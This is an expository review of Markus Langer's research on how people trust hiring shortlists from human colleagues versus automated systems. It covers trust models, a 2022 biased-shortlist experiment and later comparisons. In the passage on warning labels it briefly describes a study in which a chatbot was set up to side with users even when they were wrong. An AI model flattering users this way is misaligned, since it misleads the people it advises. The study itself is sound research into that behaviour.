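# Markus Langer's research on trust in human and automated decision support

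## What trust means in this research, and how people were expected to judge machines

Markus Langer, a professor of work and organizational psychology at the University of Freiburg in Germany, studies how people react to artificial intelligence (AI) in high-stakes decisions and how they use its advice. This interest began with a master's thesis on AI in hiring. In Langer and Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer*, Langer's stated mission is to bring more psychology into AI research and more AI research into psychology.

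Much of this work concerns trust, typically in personnel selection. A manager has to fill a post and receives a shortlist of applicants, called a preselection, from either a colleague or a computer program. The manager is the trustor, the party that trusts, and the colleague or program is the trustee. Some employers already used such programs when Langer, König and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They cite a German poll of about 200 personnel managers, probably not a representative sample, in which 11% used automated systems to analyse CVs and 2% used them to rank candidates.

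### Trust as a cycle

The definition of trust in this research comes from the study of relations between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, meaning that the trustor has something to lose. This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, and it does not depend on whether the trustor can monitor or control that party.

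This definition distinguishes trust from predictability, cooperation and hope, which ordinary speech often groups with it. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but no sensible employee trusts that boss with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for doing any harm, in which case the employee risks little and needs little trust. A farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk, but there is no other party to trust.

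Earlier authors had proposed as many as ten reasons for finding someone trustworthy, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three facets. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its data but not with an important customer. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so someone devoted to profit above all else has integrity only in the eyes of people who share that principle. Benevolence is goodwill towards this particular trustor, such as a mentor feels for a protégé. Someone can be benevolent but lack ability. For example, a well-meaning mentor can seriously damage a protégé's career by not knowing whom to tell what in the company. All three facets describe perceived trustworthiness, which is the trustor's own judgement and may not match what the trustee is really like.

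Trust also depends on the trustor, because some people trust more readily than others. Mayer and colleagues treat this propensity as a stable trait that affects trust before the trustor has learned anything about the trustee.

The model then runs in a loop. The trustor's judgement of the three facets and propensity to trust together set the level of trust. The trustor compares this with the perceived risk of the situation, meaning the likely gains and losses apart from anything to do with this trustee. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor acts on it by handing over the account or following the advice. The trustor takes a risk only at this stage, which the model calls trusting behaviour. For Mayer and colleagues, the outcome then changes the trustor's view of the trustee's ability, integrity or benevolence, and this in turn changes trust. Some earlier authors had supposed that a good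 or bad outcome changes trust directly. The difference matters because the same bad outcome can count against different facets. A manager whose employee fails at an important task may put it down to incompetence or to bad faith.

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *How and why humans trust*, started from this model for a meta-analysis of 338 studies and judged it too narrow, chiefly because it neglects the context in which people trust. This is a little unfair to Mayer and colleagues, who do discuss context, though their diagram barely includes it. They note, for instance, that employees stop doubting a manager's integrity once they learn that the manager's superiors made an odd decision. In the experiments that Hancock and colleagues pooled, the best predictors of how trustworthy a person seemed were reputation and closeness to the trustor. The experimental evidence is thin, with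 60 effect sizes compared with 2,125 correlational ones. Still, a manager can be close to a colleague but hardly to a newly installed program.

### Carrying the model over to machines

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trustees whom the trustor sees as acting with a will of their own, which is an awkward description of a program that sorts CVs. Lee and See (2004) addressed this difficulty in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability.

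Mayer and colleagues had called trust a willingness. Lee and See call it an attitude to distinguish it from beliefs, intentions and behaviour, because other factors also affect whether people use a machine they trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who trust their own skill more than the machine tend to take manual control.

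Lee and See then adapt the facets to automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why somebody built it. This last match is the loosest, because a machine has no intentions towards its user. Lee and See therefore attribute the goodwill to the designers, whose intentions the machine embodies, though they note that people readily ascribe motives to machines that talk.

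The order in which trust develops can also differ. Between people, especially in close relationships, it tends to start with reliable behaviour and end in something like faith. Lee and See describe a study of process control in which operators read what the automation was for before they saw it work, and faith came first. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed order of development and depends on what information is available.

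The loop also applies to trust in machines, but operators who distrust a machine do not use it, so they may never find out that it has improved. This problem is worst for machines that carry out actions, such as a pump controller, because an operator who has taken over by hand can no longer watch the controller at work.

People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. Engineers call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. Psychologists call the tendencies behind them automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and neglect other evidence.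 Algorithm aversion, a term that goes back to work by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, is the reluctance to use an algorithm, particularly after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a human.

### One shortlist, start to finish

Suppose the manager's firm has just bought a program that reads applications and proposes six people for interview. The manager has never seen it work, so any trust in it must rest on the vendor's description, whatever other departments say about it, and the manager's own readiness to trust.

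Langer and colleagues apply the facets to such a case. Ability is the belief that the trustee can pick suitable applicants. Integrity is the belief that its recommendations are unbiased and respect the manager's ethical standards. Benevolence is the belief that it takes the manager's interests, goals and values into account. If the manager rates the program highly enough on these facets, and a poor appointment would not be ruinous, the manager shows trusting behaviour by inviting the six and leaving the other applications unread. Rereading all the applications to check the program's choice would be the opposite, since Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk.

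The manager may need months to learn whether the new recruit is any good, but can see at once how many men and women are on the list. If five of the six are men, the manager may conclude that the program overlooked good women, which is a failure of ability, or that it favours men, which is a failure of integrity. A manager who wanted a mixed field may also conclude that the program doesn't take that wish into account. This is a trust violation, an outcome that disappoints the expectations of the trustor, here the manager. The manager starts the next round of hiring with a lower opinion of the program and probably reads more of the applications. An apology or an assurance that the problem is solved, which researchers call trust repair, may raise that opinion again.

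Every step in this story would still make sense if the trustee were a colleague instead of a program. But the manager's trust might start at a different level, fall by a different amount and recover to a different degree.

### The expectation of perfection

Langer and colleagues summarise a framework that Madhavan and Wiegmann proposed in 2007. In this framework, people see other people as adaptable and machines as invariant. They expect a machine to be nearly perfect because somebody developed it to fulfil one purpose, but they expect human beings to make mistakes. People can therefore be expected to trust a machine more than a person at first, because they have more doubt about the person's abilities, values and intentions. They can also be expected to lose more trust in a machine when it errs, because they watch it more closely and forgive it less.

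Madhavan and Wiegmann said less about what happens after trust has fallen. Other researchers, including de Visser and colleagues, extended the idea to trust repair. People may expect someone who apologises to try harder. If they think a machine doesn't change, they will presumably expect it to repeat the error until somebody updates or replaces it, so it should regain less trust.

The evidence for these expectations came from tasks in which a machine monitors, warns or controls. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies with students at Cameron University. Langer and colleagues cite this work for what they call the first-error effect, in which people who see a system make its first error realise that it is neither perfect nor constant and judge it much less trustworthy. Lee and See describe a related result that Dzindolet's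 group published in 2002, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aid unused.

In studies of simulated process control, operators' trust fell when an automatic controller developed a fault. The effect was largest immediately and diminished over time. Trust recovered slowly, and not fully, even after the controller became more reliable. A time-series equation describing this kind of pattern accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. A system's worst behaviour had the most influence on what people thought of it. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, which operators could learn to work around. Trust was also higher when a system began reliably and got worse than when it began badly and improved.

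Much of this evidence concerns only machines. A steep fall in trust after a pump controller fails does not show that trust in a human operator would have fallen less, and Lee and See note that bad experiences outweigh good ones between people as well. The most direct comparison in their review fits the framework poorly. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant and delegate control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust developed in much the same way in both, and dropped quickly when performance declined. However, trust in the trustee affected delegation more when participants thought they were delegating to a machine, while delegation to the supposed human depended on how trustworthy participants thought they themselves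 appeared.

### What might be different about hiring

When an alarm misses a danger or goes off for nothing, it seems less able to do its job. This holds even where lives are at stake. Air traffic control systems fail through misses and false alarms, and fairness plays no obvious part. A shortlist can be inaccurate, by recommending unsuitable people, but it can also be unfair. Langer and colleagues point to Amazon, which abandoned an automated system for managerial decisions, presumably because its outputs were biased. Nobody had tested whether findings about missed alarms also apply to biased outputs.

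People may also doubt that a machine should judge people at all. Langer and colleagues cite research in which people thought automated systems were less capable of such tasks than humans. People may feel that an automated assessment misses a person's complexity, dehumanizes applicants and overlooks the ethical side of the decision. These objections are much weaker when the machine is a pump. A manager who holds them is unlikely to expect a hiring program to be perfect, so its first error should damage trust less.

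The third consideration favours the machine. Several studies suggest that people see automated systems as more consistent and less biased than humans. They also suggest that people are more outraged by discrimination when a human is responsible, perhaps because they do not believe that a program actively discriminates. A mostly male shortlist that looks like prejudice when it comes from a colleague may look like a technical fault when it comes from a program, although it harms the rejected women just as much.

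These considerations lead to conflicting predictions. At first, the manager might trust the program more than the colleague, expecting programs to work, or trust it less, believing that a program shouldn't choose people. Langer and colleagues made no prediction about initial trust and registered it as an open question before they ran their own hiring experiment. After a biased shortlist, the research on alarms implies that the program will lose more trust, while the research on discrimination implies that the colleague will. Langer and colleagues sided with the older automation research and predicted a larger loss for the program, although they had just given reasons to expect the reverse. They also predicted that the program would regain less trust after an apology.

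The predictions also differ by facet of trust. For ability, the older account seems safest, so trust in the program may start higher, fall further and recover less. For benevolence, trust in the colleague should start higher, since a human being is better placed to consider what the manager wants. The accounts conflict on integrity, because a program that people believe to be impartial starts with an advantage, and a biased list may reduce trust in the colleague more. An apology from the colleague could then restore trust if the manager believes that people learn from their mistakes, or fail if the manager takes the list as evidence of a settled attitude.

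## The 2022 experiment: how trust formed, fell and recovered when hiring advice was biased

Langer and colleagues tested which predictions hold in hiring by giving people shortlists from either a colleague or an automated system. They made some of the shortlists biased, followed these with an apology, and tracked trust throughout.

### Twelve days of hiring

Participants imagined that they were responsible for selecting trainees at a large insurance company in Germany. On each of twelve imaginary days, they received a shortlist of six to eight applicants. For each applicant, they saw a computer-generated portrait and the applicant's name, age, work experience, final school grade and strengths.

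Participants judged each shortlist against the company's three goals of customer satisfaction, innovation and diversity. Only diversity mattered to the experiment. The other two made the task more realistic and the researchers' interest in diversity less obvious. Langer and colleagues chose the insurance industry because it employs about as many women as men in Germany. Before accepting or rejecting a shortlist, participants could look up statistics on all the day's applicants, including the share of women.

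The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. The groups differed in whether the shortlists came from a colleague or a system, and in whether participants read a warning that this colleague or system usually does good work but can always make errors. In rounds 5 to 8, most of the people on the shortlists were men. Before round 9, every participant received an apology stating that earlier shortlists had contained more men, although about half the applicants were women, and that the problem had been solved. The shortlists then stopped favouring men.

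In every round, participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "I would strongly rely on the colleague". They rated ability, integrity and benevolence in six of the twelve rounds. Accepting a shortlist counted as trusting behaviour.

Of the 211 people who took part, 121 remained in the main analysis. Langer and colleagues removed 13 for ignoring instructions or having technical trouble, and 77 for misremembering the experiment. Of these 77, 44 were wrong about whether they had read a warning, 30 were wrong about whether a human or a system had advised them, and 3 did not recall the mostly male shortlists. Removing people for what they remember afterwards is risky because the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment should have prevented. The remaining participants were 79% female and 93% psychology students, with a mean age of about 24. Roughly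 a quarter had some experience selecting applicants.

### Equal on average, different in every way that mattered

In the first round, participants trusted the colleague more than the system. The type of trustee accounted for 15% of the variation in trust between participants once the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = .15). This effect was sizeable compared with the .04 that the researchers had planned their sample to detect.

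Yet the two trustees scored the same on overall trustworthiness, the average of the three facets. Participants rated the system lower than the colleague on ability (.21) but higher on integrity (.10), and benevolence did not differ. For example, if the colleague scored 5 for ability, 4 for integrity and 4 for benevolence, and the system scored 4, 5 and 4, both would average 4.3. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that people see no difference between the two, and could not explain why they trust one of them more.

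The likely reason is that trust depended more on ability than on integrity. Over the whole experiment, trust correlated at .70 with ability, .32 with benevolence and .17 with integrity. The figure for integrity is misleadingly low because it combines participants who had a colleague with participants who had a system, and the system scored high on integrity but low on trust. Holding the type of trustee constant, as the published correlations allow, raises the correlation with integrity to about .42 and lowers the one with ability to about .65, so integrity did matter to trust.

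The integrity scale was also narrow. Langer and colleagues had kept only one statement about integrity after a pre-study, so they split it into two, that the trustee makes unbiased decisions and that it makes objective ones. Mayer and colleagues meant something broader by integrity. People can easily see a program as objective without believing that it has principles.

These first ratings do not fit the expectation of perfection. Participants also did not rate the colleague as more benevolent than the system, though it had seemed obvious that a human would score higher. The difference in trust hardly affected what participants did, since 85% accepted the colleague's first shortlist and 82% accepted the system's.

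### The colleague lost more trust and regained more

The human colleague lost more trust than the system after the biased shortlists, although Langer and colleagues, following Madhavan and Wiegmann, had predicted the opposite. Whether the advice came from the colleague or the system accounted for 11% of the variation in how far trust fell. The two had started level in overall trustworthiness, but the colleague ended up below the system.

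Between rounds 4 and 8, the change in trust from one round to the next never differed clearly between the trustees. This is some evidence against a first-error effect in hiring, which should make trust in the system drop suddenly at the first biased shortlist. A difference in how integrity changed was already present when participants rated that shortlist, while a clear difference in ability emerged only between rounds 5 and 7. Over the whole phase, the difference was larger for ability (.14) than for integrity (.07), and unclear for benevolence.

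Trust in the colleague also recovered more after the apology (.13), as did ratings of the colleague's integrity (.12) and ability (.09). This is consistent with the prediction that people forgive a human more readily, but the colleague's scores had also fallen further, which left more room for recovery.

Acceptance of the shortlists shows almost none of this:

| Share of shortlists accepted | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 (mostly male) | Rounds 9–12 (after the apology) |
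|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| System | 69% | 28% | 69% |
| System, with warning | 71% | 29% | 74% |
| System, without warning | 65% | 28% | 62% |

Langer and colleagues suggest that the differences in trust were too small to affect behaviour, perhaps because the system's better integrity partly made up for its lower ability. A simpler explanation may be that participants saw every shortlist before accepting it and could compare it with the full pool of applicants, so they could notice and reject a mostly male shortlist regardless of how much they trusted its source. A better test would have participants accept or reject the shortlist unseen, or decide whether to delegate the next one.

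The recovery is also hard to attribute to the apology. Every participant received the apology just as the biased shortlists stopped, so by their next ratings they had both read it and seen a balanced shortlist. The study had no control group that received balanced shortlists without an apology, which would have separated the two effects.

Research on robots suggests that the balanced shortlists accounted for much of the recovery in trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), researchers measured trust directly after a robot had failed at a construction-style task and apologised with a sad face. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information task, but the robot's successes and failures affected trust more than its apologies did. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) summarises work which found that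 no apology, promise or explanation fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after repeated violations, but that showing the robot had improved could raise trust above its starting level.

The wording of the apology makes it even harder to compare the two trustees. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six parts an apology can have: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise for the future and a request for forgiveness. The message in the hiring experiment expressed regret and said the problem was solved, but not what had caused it or who was to blame. It came from an unspecified "we". Langer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined extra training for the colleague and a software fix for the system. If so, the experiment compared two remedies as well as two trustees.

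### A warning that seemed to backfire

The warning about errors was meant to test whether a machine's errors damage trust so much because people expect it to be perfect. If so, telling people beforehand that it can err should lower their initial trust and make the later drop smaller.

In the first round, the warning had no detectable effect on trust or trustworthiness. Participants who had read it lost more trust in the system after the biased shortlists than those who had not, and regained more after the apology. In the last four rounds, those who had read the warning accepted 74% of the system's shortlists, and the others accepted 62%.

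Langer and colleagues divide the expectation of perfection into an expectation that a machine performs well and an expectation that it performs consistently, whether well or badly. Their participants did not expect a hiring system to perform well. The researchers tentatively suggest that the warning weakened the expectation of consistency. Participants who believed that the system's performance could vary would then have taken the biased shortlists as a real decline and the later apology as a sign of real improvement.

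The evidence for an effect of the warning is weak. When Langer and colleagues put back the 77 people who had misremembered the experiment, making 198 participants, most of their results held, but the effects of the warning on the difference between the trustees mostly lost significance. Leaving out people who forgot the warning is defensible, since it is unlikely to have influenced them much, but some managers using a hiring program with such a warning would forget it too. The four groups were also small, with 25 to 35 people in each.

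Participants with the warning had already accepted more of the system's shortlists before anything went wrong, 71% compared with 65%, so about half of the later gap between 74% and 62% was there from the start. The significance test also appears to treat every decision as if it came from a different person. The published chi-square of 4.13 is exactly what 104 acceptances out of 140 and 62 out of 100 would produce, but only 60 people made those 240 decisions, four each. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent decisions. A correlation of about .03 between a person's decisions would be enough to make the result nonsignificant.

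The percentages and the test result are only consistent if the group with the warning had 35 people and the group without it had 25, but the notes to the published tables give these numbers the other way round. A mistake in the notes would be harmless, but if the text has the groups reversed, the participants without the warning were the ones who accepted more shortlists after the apology.

Later experiments with chatbots also give little reason to expect a general warning to have much effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when a warning accompanied the argument and 15.3% of the time when it did not. Because students rarely followed the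 advice even without a warning, a warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample and a more specific warning. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered participants' trust in it, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or whether they wanted to make amends. As in the hiring experiment, participants' reported trust was a poor guide to how the advice affected them.

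The content of a warning seems to matter. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people handle false information from chatbots and similar systems. They found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings, and more promising but limited evidence for descriptions of where a system tends to fail. Information about errors can also raise trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told the false-alarm rate of an automated target recognition system trusted it more than people who were not, whether the rate was high or low. The hiring warning gave no rate and did not mention bias. It also began by saying that the trustee usually does good work, so participants may not have read it as much of a warning.

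### Why the system lost less trust

Trust and ability ratings may have fallen less for the system than for the colleague partly because they started lower and had less room to fall. But this cannot explain integrity, where the system started higher than the colleague and still fell less, or why overall trustworthiness started level but ended lower for the colleague.

Langer and colleagues favour the explanation that people expect programs to be consistent. People who see a program as unchanging and impartial may keep that belief through several biased shortlists, then doubt an apology that says the program has changed. This would explain both the smaller fall and the smaller recovery in trust, and it fits the warning's apparent effect.

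The same expectation could also predict the opposite, as it did for Madhavan and Wiegmann. If a program never changes and has produced four biased shortlists, it should look permanently biased. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* supports splitting the expectation of perfection in two, since it found that high expectations were largely separate from the belief that a machine works either perfectly or not at all. But only the all-or-nothing belief predicted loss of trust after errors, with stronger belief predicting a larger loss. For the consistency explanation to work, participants must have expected the program to stay the same without concluding from its errors that it was broken. Langer and colleagues asked how flexible each trustee seemed, which comes close to measuring this expectation, but they left the answers out of the article because flexibility is not one of the three main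 facets.

A third explanation is that participants suspected the colleague, but not the system, of meaning to discriminate. This explains the integrity results well. Reactions to biased chatbot output in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) are at least compatible with it, since 40% of responses treated the error as minor, 12% blamed the programming and 9% blamed the training data. However, 19% considered the error severe, and the study had no human offender for comparison.

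Suspicion of intent explains the other results less easily. The largest difference was in perceived ability, and a prejudiced colleague is not necessarily incompetent, unless participants reasoned that someone who overlooks good women is bad at selecting people. The recovery is also hard to explain. If participants had concluded that the colleague was prejudiced, a short message saying that the problem was solved should not have restored their belief in the colleague's integrity so readily.

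Langer and colleagues also suggest that people may be less likely to notice bias when it comes from a system. That is unlikely in this experiment, because all but 3 of the 198 participants recalled the mostly male shortlists, ratings of fairness and diversity fell, and participants rejected the system's biased shortlists as often as the colleague's. Real managers might well miss the pattern, since nobody tells them to check each shortlist for diversity and vendors often advertise hiring software as a way to reduce bias.

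It is also unclear how far these explanations apply to managers. Langer and colleagues expect hiring managers to react more strongly to bias than students do, because managers know it can lead to lawsuits. Most participants were young women looking at shortlists that passed over women, which may have made them less forgiving of a colleague than a more mixed group would have been.

Langer and colleagues did not ask participants why they thought the shortlists were biased. They propose doing so as a next step, and suggest that people may blame a system's error on something lasting, such as faulty programming, and a colleague's on something temporary, such as stress. That would explain why the colleague regained more trust, but not why the colleague had lost more, since stress usually makes an error easier to excuse.

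## Whether the difference between humans and machines holds in other studies

In the 2022 experiment, participants initially trusted the human colleague more than the automated system. Their trust in the colleague fell more after biased shortlists and recovered more after the apology. Later experiments mostly confirm that people initially trust a human more. Their results conflict on whether bias does more damage to trust in a human or in a machine, and few of them compare how trust recovers.

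### Who starts with more trust

Langer's group returned to the question with a simpler design. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which each participant saw a single preselected list. In one, 170 people imagined managing human resources for a company and received a list of 12 candidates from a pool of 52 men and 51 women. In the other, 154 people received a list of employees proposed for a bonus of up to 10% of their yearly salary. The list came from a human resources employee, an automated system or the two working together, and it was either balanced or mostly male. Participants accepted or rejected the list, then rated their trust in its source on a five-point scale. Roughly two thirds of the participants were psychology students.

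The regressions that Kares and colleagues published imply these average levels of trust:

| Source of the list | Hiring, balanced | Hiring, mostly male | Bonuses, balanced | Bonuses, mostly male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.92 | 2.46 | 3.35 | 2.80 |
| System | 2.20 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Human and system together | 2.93 | 2.52 | 3.45 | 3.06 |

With a balanced list, participants trusted the system less than the human by 0.72 points in hiring (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.15) and by 0.55 points for bonuses (0.04 to 1.07). In hiring, they again rated the system 0.52 points lower on ability, but 0.45 points higher on being unbiased, though the latter difference just missed statistical significance. As in 2022, these differences offset each other, so overall trustworthiness was about equal. Trust again had little to do with behaviour, since participants accepted 65% of the human's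 hiring lists and 61% of the system's, and for bonuses they accepted slightly more of the system's.

Kares and colleagues had expected people to trust the system more than the human for bonuses, because a firm can award these by clear rules and people see machines as consistent. They suggest that the two tasks were too similar, since both described each candidate with two numbers and two verbal criteria, and that participants knew too little about either task to see a difference.

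Researchers in Berlin found the same preference for humans outside personnel work. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, on loans, X-ray images and industrial process control, in which people trusted human support more than support from an AI or a conventional decision aid. In a later experiment, trust depended on the human's expertise. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, told participants in a simulated X-ray task that their advice came from an expert, an AI or a novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. The human in the hiring experiments was a colleague or a human resources employee, so participants probably imagined someone who knew the job. A manager might well trust a program more than a new trainee.

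The preference can also reverse when people know how accurate the advice is. In the prediction task of *Putting a human in the loop*, participants learned that an algorithm and another person gave equally accurate recommendations, and 66% of them delegated the decision to the algorithm. This fits the ability ratings in the hiring experiments. If people trust a system less because they doubt its ability, evidence of that ability should remove much of the gap. But the task did not involve hiring, so objections to machines judging people may not have affected the result.

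Recent comparisons also give mixed results. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that the results show neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) cites one study in which people solving a chess puzzle trusted AI teammates more than human ones. It also cites a study in which people trusted an AI assistant more than a human one when the risk was high, but trusted the two equally when it was low.

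Samson and Zaleskiewicz's own experiment suggests that the difference between humans and machines also depends on goodwill. They had 400 US residents, representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, play a trust game. Each participant had 10 tokens and chose how many to send to another player, who would receive three times that number and could return any amount or nothing. Participants read a short description of this player as a human or an AI agent, with high or low skill, who wanted what was best either for the participant or for itself. People sent an average of 5.6 tokens to humans and 4.9 to AI agents, but this gap came entirely from the self-interested players. Self-interested humans received 4.9 tokens and self-interested AI agents 3.5, while well-meaning humans and AI agents both received 6.3.

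The result is not very secure, because the interaction barely reached significance (p = .04) and each token was worth only a penny. It may also apply less to hiring, where Langer and colleagues found no difference in perceived benevolence. A player in a trust game can keep the participant's money, whereas a program that sorts applications has no obvious interests of its own, although its vendor does.

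### Adding a human

Participants in both of Kares and colleagues' experiments trusted the human and system together about as much as the human alone. They trusted the pair more than the system alone, by 0.73 standard deviations in hiring and 0.71 for bonuses. When they rated each member of the pair separately, they trusted the human about as much as a human working alone and the system about as much as a system working alone. Kares and colleagues suggest that participants saw the system as a tool that the employee used.

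This result was not certain in advance. In a 2007 study by Arkes and colleagues, which Kares and colleagues cite, patients thought less of doctors who used a computer to help with a diagnosis. However, those participants were judging someone who would treat them, while participants in the hiring research were receiving advice.

Participants trusted the pair even though they were not told what the employee did. The employee might have checked every application or only passed on the system's list. The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and calls for human oversight of them, but if the mere mention of a human raises trust, an employer can gain that trust without any real checking.

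Real involvement does not guarantee better decisions either. When participants in *Putting a human in the loop* could adjust the recommendation, the share who chose the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points. They also felt more confident in their final predictions, but the decisions became less accurate.

### Whether bias costs a human more trust

The mostly male list reduced trust in both experiments. In hiring, trust fell by 0.46 points for the human and 0.26 for the system. For bonuses, it fell by 0.55 for the human and 0.42 for the system. Trust in the human fell slightly more each time, as in 2022, but neither difference was close to significant. In hiring, the difference was 0.20 points, and the confidence interval ran from a fall 0.44 points larger for the system to one 0.85 points larger for the human. For bonuses, the difference was 0.13 points, with a similarly wide interval.

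Kares and colleagues suggest that one biased list is too weak a signal. Of the participants who saw the mostly male hiring list, 91% reported the imbalance, but a single list like that may be an accident. The four in a row that participants saw in 2022 are harder to explain that way.

The integrity ratings do not fit this explanation well. In 2022, the difference in integrity appeared with the first biased shortlist, so a single list should have produced it. In 2023, the two experiments had opposite results. The mostly male hiring list left the human's rating for being unbiased unchanged and lowered the system's by 0.36 points. The mostly male bonus list lowered the human's rating by 0.67 points and barely changed the system's. Neither contrast was significant, and together they look more like noise than a weak version of the earlier result.

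The experiments were also too small to settle whether the difference holds. Kares and colleagues planned for 191 participants in each and ended up with 170 and 154, of whom only 121 and 104 had a human or a system as their sole adviser. Each participant rated only one list, whereas the 2022 experiment measured how trust changed within the same person, which removes much of the variation between people. Even if the mostly male list had reduced trust in the human as much as it did and had not reduced trust in the system at all, each experiment would have detected the difference only about 30% of the time, given how wide the confidence intervals were. Combining the two results gives a difference of about 0.17 points, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.64, so they are very weak evidence against the 2022 finding.

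They do not support it either, and the 2022 result might be partly due to chance. Chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect, but significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect. A real but much smaller difference would be consistent with both papers.

Larger experiments on moral outrage had similar results. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either a human resources specialist or an algorithm systematically gave women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 770 participants in the main analysis rated their outrage at an average of 73 for the specialist's actions and 61 for the algorithm's. They also attributed more prejudice to the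 specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 people had not shown a significant difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues registered a larger sample and continued.

This supports the idea that people suspect a human, but not a program, of meaning to discriminate. The difference in outrage does not seem to come from ignorance about algorithms. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, it was largest for those who said they knew most about AI.

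Another of Bigman and colleagues' experiments is closer in design to the hiring studies, because its 458 participants rated their outrage at the company both before and after learning of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 11 to 60 when a specialist had screened the applications and from 24 to 65 when an algorithm had done so. The rise was smaller for the algorithm mainly because people had objected to it from the start. The final levels did not differ significantly, and the type of screener accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in the increase. If the true effect on trust is that small, a hiring experiment would need roughly 550 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

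However, a manager may feel less angry at a biased program than at a biased colleague without trusting it more or being more willing to use its next shortlist. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), researchers in Toronto, asked about fairness and use instead of anger, and participants rated the machine worse than the human. They showed 179 people in the United States ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay, supposedly made by either a credit analyst or a statistical model. Four of the predictions wrongly rejected applicants who did repay. For some participants these errors affected men and women equally, and for others all four affected women.

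Before the first error, participants rated the analyst and the model similarly. When the errors affected women, the first error lowered fairness ratings by 0.43 standard deviations more for the model than for the analyst, and willingness to let them decide on real loans by 0.46 more. In their final comments, two participants who had seen the biased analyst praised the analyst as fair. Errors that affected men and women equally produced no significant difference between the analyst and the model, but the gaps were in the same direction and some were nearly as large. It is therefore uncertain how much the bias added to the effect of the error itself.

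The feedback may explain why Mok and colleagues' results differ from those on outrage. Their participants learned after each prediction whether the applicant had repaid, so they could see when the model was wrong. Participants in the hiring experiments could not check whether a rejected woman would have done the job well. Visible mistakes make people doubt a machine's ability, while discrimination without such feedback makes them wonder about motives, which they attribute more readily to humans. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mok and colleagues' participants judged the model less fair as well as less accurate.

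### Whether people notice the bias at all

Bias in a program can reduce people's trust only if they notice it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people expect algorithms to treat everyone equally, so they are less likely to see an unequal outcome as biased when an algorithm produces it. Members of stigmatized groups shared this expectation. Kares and colleagues also cite Jago and Laurin (2022) as evidence that people react more mildly to biased algorithms. People may also be more lenient towards machines when a decision goes against them personally. Participants in *For Me or Against Me?* reacted less negatively to unfavourable decisions from an AI than from a human because they thought the AI was fairer.

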